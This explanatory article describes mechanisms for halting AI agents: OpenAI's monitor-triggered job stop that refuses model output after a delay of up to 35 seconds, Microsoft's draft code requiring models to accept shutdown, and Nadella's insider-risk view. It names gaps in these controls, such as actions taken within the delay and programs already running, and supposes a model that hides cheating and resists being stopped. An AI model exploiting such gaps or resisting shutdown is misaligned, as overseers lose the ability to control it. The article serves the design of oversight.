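1. A monitoring model detects a possible problem in a job. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
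2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identity number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software checks whether it still has permission.
4. The software refuses the request, so the agent cannot choose another action.

The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that depend on it. This design would be dangerous in a car on a motorway, but it suits research jobs, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time. The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models. The company handles its public services separately.

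Thirty-five seconds is less time than a person would need to read through a long record, but an agent can take several actions in that time. If 950 agents each took an action every five seconds, they could take 6,650 more actions before the last one stopped. Cutting off a model's output also may not stop a program the agent has already started, such as one that is deleting files.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone or something decides to stop the job, so a faster halt doesn't help if nobody orders it. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions that OpenAI revised its procedures partly because an earlier alert did not lead to the expected stop. In 2026 an outside review by METR also found gaps in the kind of internal monitoring meant to trigger such decisions.

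### A person who can always stop an agent

Microsoft argues that people must keep the final say however good automation becomes. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if they could complete it only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the company published it in September 2026, and it plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

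The company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related case in October. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that he likens an advanced model to a powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under an outsider's control. Companies already limit what such employees can do alone, and Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point.

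Stopping AI agents does not require one human supervisor for each agent. A single supervisor can halt a thousand agents with one command, and doing so unnecessarily usually causes less harm than unnecessarily stopping a thousand cars. A supervisor can also stop the agents because of a problem that no rule or monitor was designed to catch, such as a sudden change in what the company wants.

Stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation. Training a model to accept shutdown is useful, but a model that conceals cheating might also resist being stopped. OpenAI's approach of refusing the model's requests for output works even if the agent would otherwise carry on.

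Under Nadella's principle, a company running a 21-hour search also needs someone awake overnight who can recognise a serious alert and has permission to abandon a day's work without first finding a manager.
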